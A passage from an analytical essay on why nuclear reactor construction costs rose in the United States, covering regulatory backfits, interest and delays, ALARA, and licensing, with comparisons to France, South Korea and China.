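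The AEC could instead have limited how much larger each new plant could be than the largest one that had already run for a few years. This limit would have resembled the adjustable cap on scaling that Koh and Sanguanmoo propose, and the AEC could have set it without knowing in detail how a large reactor might fail. It would probably have delayed the largest plants until the early 1970s, and utilities would have burned more coal in the meantime, causing more pollution. But utilities would have seen how 500-megawatt plants performed before ordering dozens of larger ones, some of which needed expensive changes when the AEC imposed new requirements during construction.

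## Why American reactors became so expensive, 1967 to 1990

Reactors that American utilities began building in the late 1960s cost about $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity, and those they began ten years later cost up to nine times as much. These figures are overnight costs, which exclude interest, and are adjusted for inflation to 2010 dollars.

IFP's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) takes these figures from a 2016 study by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus. They collected the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries and found that the United States was an outlier, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*.

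### Costs before and after Three Mile Island

Reactor costs had been climbing for a decade before 28 March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, though popular accounts often date the trouble to that accident. Between 1967 and 1972 utilities began 48 reactors that they finished before the accident. Kemp and Van Doren (2022), in *Nuclear Power in the Context of Climate Change*, report from the 2016 study that overnight costs rose by 190 percent over those years, so the last of these reactors cost almost three times as much as the first. Utilities finished another 51 after the accident. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, reports that their median cost was 2.8 times that of the earlier group.

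In January 1978, fourteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, Montgomery and Quirk reported that the cost per kilowatt of newly finished reactors had risen by 136 percent between 1972 and 1976, while prices in general had risen by 34 percent.

Overnight costs exclude the interest that builds up during construction, so they make slow projects look cheaper than they were. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) consider this a serious drawback in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*. They also note that 40 percent of American reactor cancellations came before the Three Mile Island accident.

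The Energy Information Administration's 1986 *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* records construction times and costs for 75 plants that utilities began between 1966 and 1977. The costs in the table are overnight costs per kilowatt, in 1982 dollars.

| Construction began | Plants | Cost: first estimate / final | Months to build: first estimate / final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | $298 / $623 | 52 / 91 |
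| 1968–69 | 26 | $361 / $1,062 | 55 / 107 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | $404 / $1,407 | 59 / 132 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | $594 / $1,891 | 65 / 131 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | $615 / $2,346 | 68 / 132 |
| 1976–77 | 5 | $794 / $2,132 | 74 / 112 |

Utilities made all the first estimates before the accident, and even those estimates more than doubled. The improvement in the last row is misleading because the sample leaves out plants that would still be unfinished at the end of 1986. With interest included, the cost rose from about $700 to $3,100 per kilowatt. The statisticians attributed three-quarters of that increase to the extra labour, materials, equipment and land that each kilowatt required.

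### How the ratchet worked

Bernard Cohen, a physicist at the University of Pittsburgh, compared nuclear regulation to a ratchet wrench, which tightens a bolt but never loosens it. In a regulatory ratchet, officials keep adding requirements and almost never remove any. Many new requirements also applied to plants that American builders had already started. Engineers call such a change to an existing or half-built plant a backfit.

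The process usually began when somebody discovered a new way for a reactor to fail. The AEC, or from 1975 the NRC, would issue guidance on how to prevent it. IFP quotes a 1981 book by Charles Komanoff, an energy consultant and critic of the industry, who counted 21 regulatory guides in 1971 and 143 in 1978. Engineers had to redesign part of the plant to meet each new requirement. If workers had already built that part, they might have to tear it out, and the change could affect other systems nearby. For instance, a new pipe might need a hole through an existing beam, and if the beam couldn't take a hole, the engineers had to reroute the piping while other crews waited.

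The utility paid interest throughout the delay. The longer a plant took, the more likely another requirement would arrive before it opened, so one backfit could lead to the next. Builders also refused to quote a fixed price for a job that kept changing, so utilities had to pay them whatever the work cost plus a fee. This gave the builders little reason to economise.

Paperwork slowed construction further. When two components blocked each other at an ordinary power station, the crew moved one of them. At Diablo Canyon in California, the crew had to record the conflict, send it to an engineer, and wait days or weeks for an approved drawing, and this happened thousands of times.

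A 1980 study of nuclear construction workers found that they lost 11 hours a week waiting for materials and tools, 8 hours to overcrowding and poor coordination between crews, and 5.75 hours redoing work. Because rework was the smallest of these losses, much of the waste looks like bad management, though frequent design changes also make it harder for managers to get the right materials to the site on time.

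Komanoff argued that even regulators who weren't overcautious had to keep tightening the rules as the industry expanded if they wanted to stop the total risk of an accident from growing. If a country has ten times as many reactors, each must be ten times safer to keep that risk the same.

### What a delay costs

Suppose a plant costs $1 billion to build. The utility borrows the money at 8 percent in five equal parts, one at the start of each year. When the plant opens at the end of the fifth year, the utility owes $1.27 billion.

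Now suppose the regulator orders a change just before the plant opens that costs $50 million and takes a year. Interest on the existing debt adds another $101 million, twice the cost of the work. If a series of such changes delays the plant by four years, interest alone raises the debt by 36 percent, to $1.72 billion, not counting the extra work. If the same four years had passed before construction started, the utility would have owed almost no extra interest, so a slow construction permit is much less expensive than a late backfit.

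Komanoff (1985) points out in *Dismal Science Meets Dismal Subject* that these sums overstate what delay costs the public. With interest at 10 percent, customers are no worse off paying for a $3.3 billion plant next year than for a $3 billion plant today, because they keep their money for a year. But they lose a year of the plant's electricity, which is a large loss if the utility has to burn oil instead and a small one if it already has power to spare.

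The 8 percent also includes inflation. The Energy Information Administration calculated that the interest rate on reactor loans, after inflation, was below zero in five years between 1971 and 1981. Delays in the 1970s therefore added much more to a plant's reported cost than to its real cost. After 1981 real interest rates were high, and utilities with half-finished plants from the mid-1970s had large debts.

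### From Calvert Cliffs to Browns Ferry

Two events in 1971 affected most of the reactors then on order. The first concerned emergency cooling, on which the safety of large reactors now depended. In small-scale tests at a government site in Idaho, most of the emergency water failed to reach the heated core. The AEC issued stricter interim requirements that June. Montgomery and Quirk cite a trade magazine's report that the requirements would delay five plants and add $4 million to the cost of a typical reactor.

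The Union of Concerned Scientists and other critics thought the new requirements were too weak. The AEC held public hearings from January 1972 until well into 1973, producing more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Some of the government's own engineers testified that they also had doubts about the cooling systems. The final rule set a maximum temperature for the metal tubes that hold the fuel, and some plants had to run below full power to comply.

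The other event was a court ruling on the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. A 1969 law required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects, and the AEC had interpreted it narrowly. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC had to consider all of a plant's environmental effects, including the warm water it released, before issuing a licence. The decision affected 88 reactors at some stage of permitting, construction or licensing, according to a 1977 study that Pielke cites. By October 1972 it had delayed construction at 48 plants.

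Neither event added much to the cost of equipment, but there were many others like them. In 1974 the AEC estimated that safety and environmental changes from 1971 to 1973 had added about $90 per kilowatt to the cost of a large plant, at a time when utilities expected to pay around $600.

Congress abolished the AEC in 1974, largely because critics no longer trusted one agency to both promote and regulate reactors. The NRC, which opened in January 1975, only regulated them. This may have made it more willing to impose costs on the industry, but the number of regulatory guides had already been growing fast under the AEC, so the split can't have started the growth in regulation.

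Two months later, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the foam around some electrical cables. The main safety systems and their backups had cables in the same room, so a single fire disabled both. Kemp and Van Doren write that the NRC responded by requiring the cables to be in separate rooms, and that plant owners argued for decades that its fire rules were unnecessary and too expensive. They also suggest that the industry might have separated the cables without being told to, although it had not done so before the fire.

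### The accident and its backfits

At Three Mile Island a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control panel misled the operators, who thought the reactor had too much water and cut the flow from the emergency cooling system. About half the core melted. The containment held, and the small amount of radiation that escaped had no measurable effect on health.

The NRC stopped issuing operating licences for most of a year and drew up a long list of changes to control rooms, operator training, equipment and emergency plans. According to IFP, these changes added an estimated 10 percent to the labour cost of a new plant and 15 percent to its material cost. That is much less than the difference in cost between plants finished before the accident and those finished after it. Some of the remaining difference came from the difficulty of changing plants that were nearly complete, and some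 from causes that were already raising costs before 1979.

Operating plants needed retrofits too. Touran (2020), a nuclear engineer, puts the average cost of these retrofits at about 28 percent of a plant's capital cost. Only 12 percent of that spending resulted from Three Mile Island. Other rules accounted for half, and the owners' own improvements for the rest.

### Radiation "as low as reasonably achievable"

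Critics of nuclear regulation often blame ALARA, the principle that plants must keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are already under the legal limit. The principle comes from scientists who advised governments on radiation in the 1950s. They could not show that any dose was completely safe, so they assumed that even a very small one carries a proportionately small risk of cancer. On that assumption, every reduction in dose does some good, and the question is how much to pay for it.

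The AEC applied the principle to releases from power plants in 1970, and the NRC added numerical criteria in 1975. A reactor's design had to keep the yearly dose to anyone living nearby to a few thousandths of a rem, between 1 and 2 percent of what Americans receive from natural sources. Owners also had to install any equipment that would reduce the total dose to people within 50 miles for less than $1,000 per person-rem (one rem to one person, or a thousandth of a rem to each of a thousand people).

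Jack Devanney, an engineer, argues in *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020) that the principle makes cheap nuclear power impossible. If a plant costs less than its competitors, the regulator can always say that its owner could reasonably afford more protection. The $1,000 figure is a partial answer, because it limited what owners had to spend to reduce releases. At a common modern estimate of one fatal cancer for every 2,000 person-rem, the NRC was asking owners to spend up to $2 million to prevent a death, or about $12 million in today's money. That is close to the value American agencies now place on a life saved, so the figure was not extravagant under that estimate. Many critics, however, believe that very small doses do no harm, in which case the spending saved no lives.

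The principle probably explains little of the rise in construction costs. It covers routine releases and workers' doses, whereas most of the expensive changes of the 1970s were meant to prevent accidents. Regulators would have required stronger pipe supports, separate cables and extra cooling pumps even without it. It may have had an indirect effect, since the same assumption about small doses raises the estimated death toll of a large accident. Nobody seems to have measured its share of construction costs.

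### Was licensing to blame?

Applications for construction permits took an average of 12 months if filed in 1966 and 38 months if filed in 1970. In the mid-1970s, a team at Harvard and MIT led by I. C. Bupp compared the costs of finished plants and found that plants with longer licensing periods cost more, while the time spent on site made no significant difference. Bupp mostly blamed opponents who used the hearings to make reactors more expensive.

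Montgomery and Quirk thought the sample too small and the plants too different for statistical analysis, so they examined the history of each application. They found that uncontested applications had also slowed down, taking an average of 8.7 months in 1966 and 28.3 months in 1970. The 1970 average is unreliable because it covers only three applications, but it suggests that opponents did not cause all of the delay. The AEC's staff had more applications than they could handle, and manufacturers had more orders than they could fill. A trade survey in March 1970 attributed delays at 21 plants to late delivery of reactor vessels and delays at 28 to labour trouble. Montgomery and Quirk concluded that such bottlenecks explain most of the rise in cost before 1970, and that the main cause afterwards was the environmental reviews and stricter safety standards that opponents had helped to bring about.

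The Energy Information Administration compared its 75 plants statistically to estimate the effect of each factor with the others held constant. Starting a plant a year later raised its overnight cost by about 9 percent, which the agency attributed to new rules and the industry's growing experience together. It could not separate the two because both increased steadily over time. Kemp and Van Doren cite other studies from the period in which regulation raised costs by 10 to 25 percent a year, but any study that uses the passage of time to measure regulation has the same problem.

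The agency also found that a plant that took 1 percent longer to build needed 1.2 percent more labour and materials. It warned against concluding that faster construction would save money, because a long schedule could be a sign of backfits, design mistakes, idle workers or low morale, and the agency couldn't tell these apart from its data. The link between construction time and cost also undermined the case for large reactors. A 25 percent increase in size would have cut the cost per kilowatt by 12 percent if it hadn't lengthened construction. But larger plants took longer to build, and the extra cost associated with the longer schedule more than cancelled the saving.

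Utilities that managed their own construction projects built plants for about 35 percent less than those that hired an outside firm, and only their costs fell as they gained experience. Some of that gap may exist because the most capable utilities were probably more willing to manage their own projects.

### Comparing reactors with coal plants

Inflation, higher interest rates and rising construction wages affected every kind of power station, so coal plants provide a useful comparison. In research from 1979 to 1981, Komanoff found that reactors and coal plants cost about the same per kilowatt to build at the start of the 1970s. By 1978 a reactor cost 1.5 times as much, even though new coal plants by then had expensive equipment to clean their smoke. He predicted a ratio of between 1.75 and 2.65 for the mid-to-late 1980s, and by 1985 the actual ratio was 2.0 to 2.5. A reactor's cheaper fuel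 could make up for the difference only if the reactor cost no more than 1.2 to 1.4 times as much as a coal plant.

The comparison shows that something specific to reactors drove much of the increase, though it can't show whether that was the rules or how the industry coped with them. Komanoff wrote that new and more strictly applied safety requirements were the "root cause", together with managers' failure to adapt to them.

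Cohen judged the regulators more harshly in his 1990 book, *The Nuclear Energy Option*. Using the government's engineering estimates for a standard plant in different years, he found that the real cost of labour and materials had about doubled between the early 1970s and 1980. Construction had also lengthened from 7 years to 12, which he calculated had doubled the final cost again. He concluded that the regulatory ratchet had made reactors four times as expensive, after adjusting for inflation.

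The first doubling agrees fairly well with other evidence, but Cohen's second is doubtful. He treats interest and price rises during construction as a real cost, although real interest rates were often negative, and he assumes that regulators caused all the delay. Many utilities slowed their own projects. After the oil crisis of 1973, demand for electricity grew much less than they had expected, and some could not raise the money to continue. Montgomery and Quirk quote a trade magazine's estimate that 36 percent of the reactors under construction had their schedules set back in 1974, by an average of two years, mostly because the utilities had decided to wait.

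### Where the extra money went

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) has better data on what utilities were paying for. It divides the cost of one standard Westinghouse plant into 61 accounts and compares 1976 with 1987. The reactor design did not change between those years, and indirect costs such as engineering, supervision, temporary buildings and payroll taxes accounted for 72 percent of the increase.

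Workers also installed less per hour. Between 1976 and 1987, the amount of steel they placed per hour on containment buildings fell by 40 percent and the amount of concrete by half. Productivity fell in the rest of the construction industry too, but five to six times more slowly.

Eash-Gates and colleagues then tried to explain the rise in the cost of the containment building alone, from 1976 to 2017. They attributed about 30 percent of the increase to safety staff and inspectors interfering with the work, another 30 percent to research and new designs, and most of the rest to a decline in workers' performance not directly linked to safety rules. IFP presents the first figure as regulation's minimum share of the cost increase for whole plants between 1976 and 1988, which the study doesn't show. The direct cost of the containment was only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's total in those years. The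 first figure also depends on judgement, because the researchers had to decide how much of the fall in productivity to assign to each cause, and some of the new designs were a response to safety concerns.

Another explanation is the lack of a common design. Four manufacturers sold reactors in dozens of versions, and each utility hired its own engineers to design the buildings around them, so builders had little chance to learn from one plant to the next. But Eash-Gates and colleagues found that for three of the four most common reactor designs, the first plant was the cheapest. Repeating the reactor design was evidently not enough to lower costs while the rest of the plant and the rules kept changing.

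Blame for the rising costs is hard to divide partly because the causes multiply each other. Suppose new rules increase the amount of work in a plant by half, and poor management doubles the cost of each unit of work. A plant that would have cost $100 million now costs $300 million. The rules alone would have added $50 million and the poor management alone $100 million. The remaining $50 million arises only because both happened at once, and more data would not help assign it to one or the other.

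The evidence clearly shows that regulation had a significant effect on cost, but also that it didn't cause all of the increase. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* complains that some supporters of nuclear power deny the effect was significant. St. Lucie 2 in Florida opened in 1983 after six years of construction, at a cost of $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, while other utilities working under the same federal rules spent up to $11,000. One good result doesn't show that every utility could have matched it, but the rules clearly did not make the worst outcomes inevitable.

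### What the rules bought

American reactors ran much better in the decades after the accident. In 1980 they produced about 56 percent of the electricity they could have generated by running at full power all year. That share rose to 66 percent in 1990 and 88 percent in 2000, enough to cut a plant's construction cost per unit of electricity by over a third. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven a year per reactor to fewer than one.

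The NRC does not deserve all the credit. In December 1979 utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspected its members' plants, compared their results and shamed the worst performers in front of other chief executives. Later, many states opened their electricity markets to competition and utilities sold reactors to specialised companies. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram estimated in 2012 that these changes raised output at those plants by about 10 percent. Most of these gains came from better training, maintenance and management, which cost far less than rebuilding half-finished plants.

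It is harder to say how much the risk of a meltdown fell. A large government study in 1975 estimated it at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1982 researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory estimated it at between 1.7 and 4.5 in 1,000, based on how close mishaps from 1969 to 1979 had come to causing a meltdown. The industry's institute said this was far too high. Since Three Mile Island, American plants have operated for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another meltdown. Even the lower Oak Ridge estimate implies about seven in that time, so either the risk fell sharply or Oak Ridge had overestimated it.

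The accident record alone can't show whether the risk of a reactor accident changed. Three Mile Island happened after roughly 450 reactor-years of commercial operation, about a tenth of the way through the record. If the risk had stayed constant, a single accident would still have had about a one in ten chance of happening that early.

A rough calculation shows that whether the safety rules were worth their cost depends on how likely meltdowns were without them and how much damage those meltdowns would have done. Suppose the rules caused a third of the rise in overnight cost between plants begun in 1966–67 and those begun in 1974–75. For a plant of 1,000 megawatts, that is about $570 million in 1982 dollars. If the rules cut the yearly risk of a meltdown from 1.7 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, they would prevent 0.064 meltdowns over a plant's 40-year life, at a cost of about $9 billion per meltdown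 prevented. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, while the Fukushima accident of 2011 has cost Japan several times $9 billion, even after adjusting for inflation. The rules were therefore worth their cost if most meltdowns would have been like Fukushima, but not if most would have been like Three Mile Island. If the yearly risk was already 1 in 20,000 before the rules, as estimated in 1975, they could have prevented very few meltdowns.

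### Were the rules too early, or the plants?

Lang (2017) calculates that nuclear power could now cost about a tenth of what it does if costs had kept falling as they did before the late 1960s. This assumes that the early trend could have lasted. But the early reactors were small demonstration plants, followed by turnkey plants that manufacturers sold at a loss. As Koomey and colleagues argue, falling costs among such plants are weak evidence of what 1,000-megawatt reactors would have cost to build.

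Most of the expensive rules don't fit the definition of a premature rule, because regulators wrote them after learning of a specific danger. The NRC wrote its fire rules after a fire. The AEC began to consider earthquakes seriously after a utility proposed a plant at Bodega Bay in California, near the San Andreas fault, and it set standards for tornadoes after an application to build where tornadoes were common. Utilities, however, planned most of their plants early, when few reactors were running. At the end of 1971, by Montgomery and Quirk's count, 21 commercial reactors were operating and 89 more were between the first application and full operation. At the end of 1974 the figures were 46 and 141. Engineers had to apply whatever they learned from the running reactors to a much larger number that had already been designed.

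The emergency cooling rules are the best candidate for premature regulation. The AEC spent years studying what would happen if the largest pipe in a reactor suddenly broke. The 1975 risk study found that small leaks and human error were more likely than a large break to cause a meltdown, and the accident at Three Mile Island involved both. Even so, the emergency cooling system there started as intended and would probably have saved the core if the operators had left it running.

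A better criticism is that regulators had no good test for whether a backfit was worth its cost. The AEC's 1970 rule let the agency order any backfit that would give "substantial, additional protection", and didn't require it to weigh the expense. The NRC adopted a cost test in 1985, but a court struck down the rule in 1987, and the NRC issued a revised version in 1988. By then utilities had finished or cancelled almost every plant.

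A cost test in 1970 would have prevented some wasteful rework. A broader exemption for plants under construction would have saved much more, but at a larger risk. Regulators usually exempt existing equipment because they expect newer and safer models to replace it. But utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and the end of the century, so most of the plants the country still runs are ones that an exemption would have covered.

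## The same kind of reactor in France and South Korea

No one can tell from American records what reactors would have cost under steadier rules, because the rules, the size of the plants and the economy all changed together. France and South Korea offer a partial comparison. Both built light-water reactors descended from American designs, but in each country a single state-owned utility bought them in batches and repeated each design many times. Both also started later, so they copied plants that American companies had already paid to develop.

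### France changes nothing until the next series

In 1970 France gave up its own gas-cooled reactor design and chose to build Westinghouse reactors under licence. After the oil crisis of 1973, the government announced orders for about 13,000 megawatts within two years. The state utility, Électricité de France (EDF), eventually built 58 reactors in six series. *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (Grubler, 2009) gives an average construction time of 76 months, compared with 108 for a large sample of American reactors.

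EDF managed construction itself and refused to alter a design partway through a series. Marcel Boiteux, its former head, recalled that when an engineer had a good idea, the company filed it for the next series, "but right now, we change nothing". French regulators allowed this. They belonged to the industry ministry or answered to the state's atomic research agency, and Grubler found no documented case between 1970 and 1999 in which they acted against the bodies running the programme. EDF did improve safety, but mostly in new series.

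The construction times below are Grubler's. The overnight costs are averages of official figures for each pair of reactors, in 2010 euros.

| Series | Reactors | Size (megawatts) | Months to build | Average cost per kilowatt | Cheapest and dearest pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 6 | 900 | 63 | €870 | €840 / €900 |
| CP1 | 18 | 900 | 65 | €1,070 | €820 / €1,250 |
| CP2 | 10 | 900 | 67 | €1,120 | €980 / €1,250 |
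| P4 | 8 | 1,300 | 78 | €1,280 | €1,130 / €1,530 |
| P'4 | 12 | 1,300 | 90 | €1,220 | €1,080 / €1,360 |
| N4 | 4 | 1,450 | 126 | €1,440 | €1,250 / €1,640 |

### Did French costs rise by half or more than triple?

For years, outsiders had no cost figures for individual French reactors. In *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, Grubler (2010) worked from the programme's total spending each year. He divided each year's total among the plants being built by assuming that spending on a reactor rises to a peak partway through construction and then falls. He estimated that the last series cost about 3.5 times as much per kilowatt as the early reactors. Such a large increase, even in France, suggested that rising costs were part of the technology.

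In 2012 the national audit office, the Cour des comptes, published what EDF had spent on each pair of reactors. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012) used these figures in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* and found that costs had risen by a factor of only 1.5 between the first plant, Fessenheim, and the last, Civaux. Chooz, the other plant in the last series, the N4, cost almost twice as much as Fessenheim, and the average for that series is about 1.65 times the average for the first.

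Grubler's estimates were fairly accurate for the early reactors but much too high for the later ones. His method was weakest at the end of the programme, when so few reactors were under construction that a small error in the spending data or the dates could greatly change the cost per kilowatt. His totals also included interest, which the audited figures exclude, and the last series took twice as long to build as the first. Adding interest at a real rate of 5 percent would bring the increase from 1.65 times to about 1.9 times, still far below 3.5.

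Koomey, Grubler and a third author object that the auditors arbitrarily left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and pre-opening costs. But spreading this sum evenly across all the reactors would hardly change the trend. To bring the increase back to 3.5 times, about €9.5 billion of it would have to belong to the four N4 reactors. French costs probably rose by between 50% and 100%.

The audited figures also show that repetition lowered costs. In each of the last three series, the first pair of reactors was the most expensive. The second pair at Paluel cost almost a quarter less than the first, and Civaux cost almost a quarter less than Chooz. In the United States, by contrast, the first plant of a design was usually the cheapest.

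Escobar Rangel and Lévêque estimate that each earlier reactor of the same type and size lowered the cost by about 1 percent in total, while each earlier reactor of any kind was associated with a rise of about 1 percent. Repeating a type and size therefore roughly offset the upward trend in cost. These estimates are fragile because the data cover only 29 pairs of reactors, and size, experience and construction time all rose together. An ordinary regression found no significant effect for any of the three.

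The reasons each new series tended to cost more are less clear. Grubler thinks costs rose because EDF wanted bigger reactors, manufacturers wanted French components and the research agency wanted its own design, and that safety mattered little. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque give safety a larger role, because reactors with fewer unplanned outages and automatic shutdowns had cost more to build. But those measures mostly reflect how smoothly a plant runs, and are weak evidence of what its safety features cost.

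Steady orders also left France with too many reactors, an expense that costs per kilowatt don't include. Officials had forecast in 1973 that the country would need 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, but it needed about 430. American utilities cancelled plants when demand fell short, whereas France cut its new orders and stretched out the remaining work to keep its skilled workers. Even so, France exported about a fifth of its reactors' output and often ran them below full power.

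### The EPR

EDF's next reactor, the European Pressurised Reactor (EPR), ended this record of moderate costs. French and German companies designed it with four separate sets of safety systems. Like EDF's 1,300- and 1,450-megawatt reactors, it has two containment walls, but its inner wall also has a steel lining. In 2006 EDF expected the first French EPR, Flamanville 3, to cost €3.3 billion and start in 2012. According to the Cour des comptes' *La filière EPR* (2025), it joined the grid in December 2024 and cost €13.2 billion to build. Both sums are in 2015 euros. The construction cost was about €8,000 per kilowatt, roughly five times that of the N4 reactors after inflation.

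In the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, Ted Nordhaus blames safety requirements for the EPR's cost. He writes that the reactor needs about twice as much steel and cement per megawatt as any earlier commercial reactor, and that its cost would never come near that of the older French plants, however many were built.

The 2006 budget casts doubt on how much of the cost this explains. It already covered the steel lining and the four sets of safety systems, yet it was only about 30 percent higher per kilowatt than the cost of the N4 reactors. EDF may have badly underestimated the cost of building those features. But the cost then quadrupled although the design had included them from the start, and the auditors point to poor project management, unrealistic estimates and an industry that had lost its skills.

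One safety standard did have a measurable cost, but EDF had chosen it. The standard required main steam pipes so strong that EDF's safety analysis could treat a break as practically impossible. Some of its contractors' welds fell short. EDF knew of problems in 2013 but didn't tell the regulator until 2017. Repairing one group of welds cost about €1.5 billion, or 15 percent of the overrun, and much of that expense came from poor work discovered late.

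EDF's planned successor, the EPR2, goes back to a single containment, has three sets of safety systems and uses far fewer types of door and pipe. In late 2023 EDF estimated that six reactors would cost about €8,100 per kilowatt, some 15 percent less than Flamanville at constant prices. Part of that saving should come from building six, which leaves little to attribute to the features EDF removed. The comparison can't show the full cost of modern safety requirements because the EPR2 must still meet most of them. EDF had also already raised its estimate by 30 percent since 2022.

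The EPR's record also varies between countries. The two EPRs at Taishan in China opened five years late and 60 percent over budget. At Olkiluoto in Finland, the builders' costs rose from €2.3 billion to €9.5 billion and the plant was 13 years late. At Hinkley Point in England, EDF's estimate rose by almost half between 2019 and 2024, after adjusting for inflation, partly because the British regulator had required design changes.

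### South Korea's falling costs

South Korea first bought nine reactors of three foreign designs. Through a programme launched in 1984, it then settled on a standard plant derived from an American design. Pielke gives the overnight costs of South Korean reactors per kilowatt, in 2010 dollars. The first reactor, Kori 1, begun in 1972, cost about $3,500. Hanbit 5 and 6, begun in 1997, cost $1,690. Four larger reactors begun between 2008 and 2013 cost between $1,760 and $2,060.

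The usual explanation is that one state-owned company, now called Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, kept ordering nearly the same plant, so its engineers and suppliers could apply what they learned on one project to the next. This is plausible, but the single buyer, the repeated design and the steady orders arrived together, so the Korean record can't show which mattered most. The size of the fall in costs also depends on measuring from Kori 1. Nordhaus notes that the imported reactors cost about as much as many of the standard ones that followed, which suggests repetition did more to keep costs steady than to cut them.

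The data are weak too. The costs come from the utility, and no outsider has audited them. Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues, in *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, point out that the 2016 study that published them gives the number of Korean reactors as 24, 25, 26 and 28 in different places. They suspect that the utility supplied estimates for unfinished plants, and later events support them. The study lists construction times of 72 to 79 months for the four newest reactors. But two of these, Shin-Hanul 1 and 2, didn't open until 2022 and 2024, more than ten years after work began, so the study can't include their final costs.

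A forgery scandal raised another doubt about the Korean costs. In 2012 investigators found that suppliers had forged quality certificates for thousands of reactor parts. In 2013 they found faked test results for control cables that had to work during an accident, and the utility had to replace the cables at Shin-Kori 3 and 4, which were still under construction. The forgeries probably saved little compared with the price of a plant. But some Korean reactors did not meet the standards in their paperwork, so their costs do not quite show what meeting those standards would have cost.

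### The dispute over comparing countries

The Korean figures are important to the Breakthrough Institute's 2016 study by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, which concluded that there is "no inherent cost escalation trend" in nuclear technology. Koomey and colleagues reply that South Korea is the only one of the study's seven countries where costs fell in the modern era, so the strongest evidence for the conclusion comes from the least-checked figures. They add that combining countries into one global trend makes little sense because crews build nuclear plants on site under local laws.

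Both sets of critics object that the study leaves out interest, which by its own account made up 46 percent of the average American reactor's upfront cost. But American plants took longest to build, so including interest would probably widen the cost gap between them and French and Korean plants.

Gilbert and colleagues also cite their own data on 180 reactors, of which more than 97 percent went over budget. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) reply in *Apples and oranges* that the critics confuse overruns with trends in actual costs, and they are right. If every reactor in a country has a budget of $2,000 per kilowatt and costs $3,000, all of them overrun by half but costs never rise from one to the next. The doubts about the Korean data remain, but the study's weaker claim holds without South Korea, since the audited French figures confirm that costs rose far less in France than in the United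 States.

### China

The newest evidence is a 2025 study of China's 58 operating reactors by Liu, He, Qiu and Kammen, which Pielke summarises. The plant at Daya Bay, begun in 1987 with imported French technology, cost about $5,180 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars. The latest Hualong One reactors, which are a Chinese design, cost about $1,300. The share of Chinese-made components predicted a plant's cost better than any other factor the researchers tested, and those components cost about half as much as imported ones.

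Cheaper components can't fully explain the lower cost. Even if components had been the entire cost of Daya Bay, halving their price would have reduced it only to about $2,600. Repeated construction, experienced crews and an unusually expensive first plant probably account for much of the rest. Low wages help to explain why Chinese costs are below Western ones. Gilbert and colleagues also report doubts about the reliability of China's nuclear data. But the Hualong One has a double containment, like the EPR, and if its reported cost is even roughly right, such features don't have to make a reactor expensive everywhere.

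### The content of rules, their stability or the industry

The comparison gives only limited support to the view that the content of safety rules drove up American costs. French costs at most doubled over six series of reactors, and that increase includes the effects of larger reactors and new designs as well as every safety improvement EDF made. American costs rose several times as much in about a decade. The content of the rules could explain this difference only if American rules required far more than French practice did. They may have required somewhat more, since French regulators were so weak, but only a detailed comparison of the two sets of requirements could show how much.

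The case against changing rules during construction is stronger. EDF saved its changes for the next series, and costs within a series stayed fairly steady, while American builders tore out finished work. But stable requirements did not keep costs down at Flamanville, where the auditors mainly criticized EDF and its suppliers.

Flamanville also shows the limits of state ownership, since the same company built the cheap reactors of the 1980s and the expensive one that followed. When work began at Flamanville in 2007, France had not started a reactor since the early 1990s, and many of the people who knew how to build one had retired. Costs and construction times had already risen on the N4 reactors, when orders were becoming scarce. A steady flow of similar projects seems to matter more than who owns them. Several private utilities in Japan also built reactors quickly, in about 48 months on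 average, although Pielke's figures show costs rising from the 1980s as the plants grew larger.

We can't fully separate the effects of stable rules from those of a concentrated industry in the French and Korean records. EDF could refuse changes partly because France had no independent regulator to insist on them until 2006. This kept construction cheap, but it would also have made a real danger easier to ignore. A committee reviewing the EPR2 now calls it "crucial" to freeze the requirements until all six reactors are built. The regulator accepts that stability would help, but wants EDF to apply the lessons of earlier EPRs to the first EPR2.

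## Licensing a new reactor design under rules written for older ones

All power reactors now running in the United States are light-water reactors, a type that owes its early lead to the navy. A company that wants to build another type has to license it under rules that regulators wrote for light-water plants, in some cases in the late 1960s. Licensing is a more direct test of regulatory lock-in than construction costs because the mismatch between the rules and the new design is in the text of the rules, which makes its age and effects easier to trace.

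### What the rules assume

The main licensing rules are Parts 50 and 52 of the federal nuclear code. Under Part 50's two-step procedure, which dates from the 1950s, an applicant gets a construction permit and then an operating licence. Part 52, which the NRC added in 1989, lets a manufacturer get a standard design certified once. A utility can then apply for a single licence to build and run a reactor of that design.

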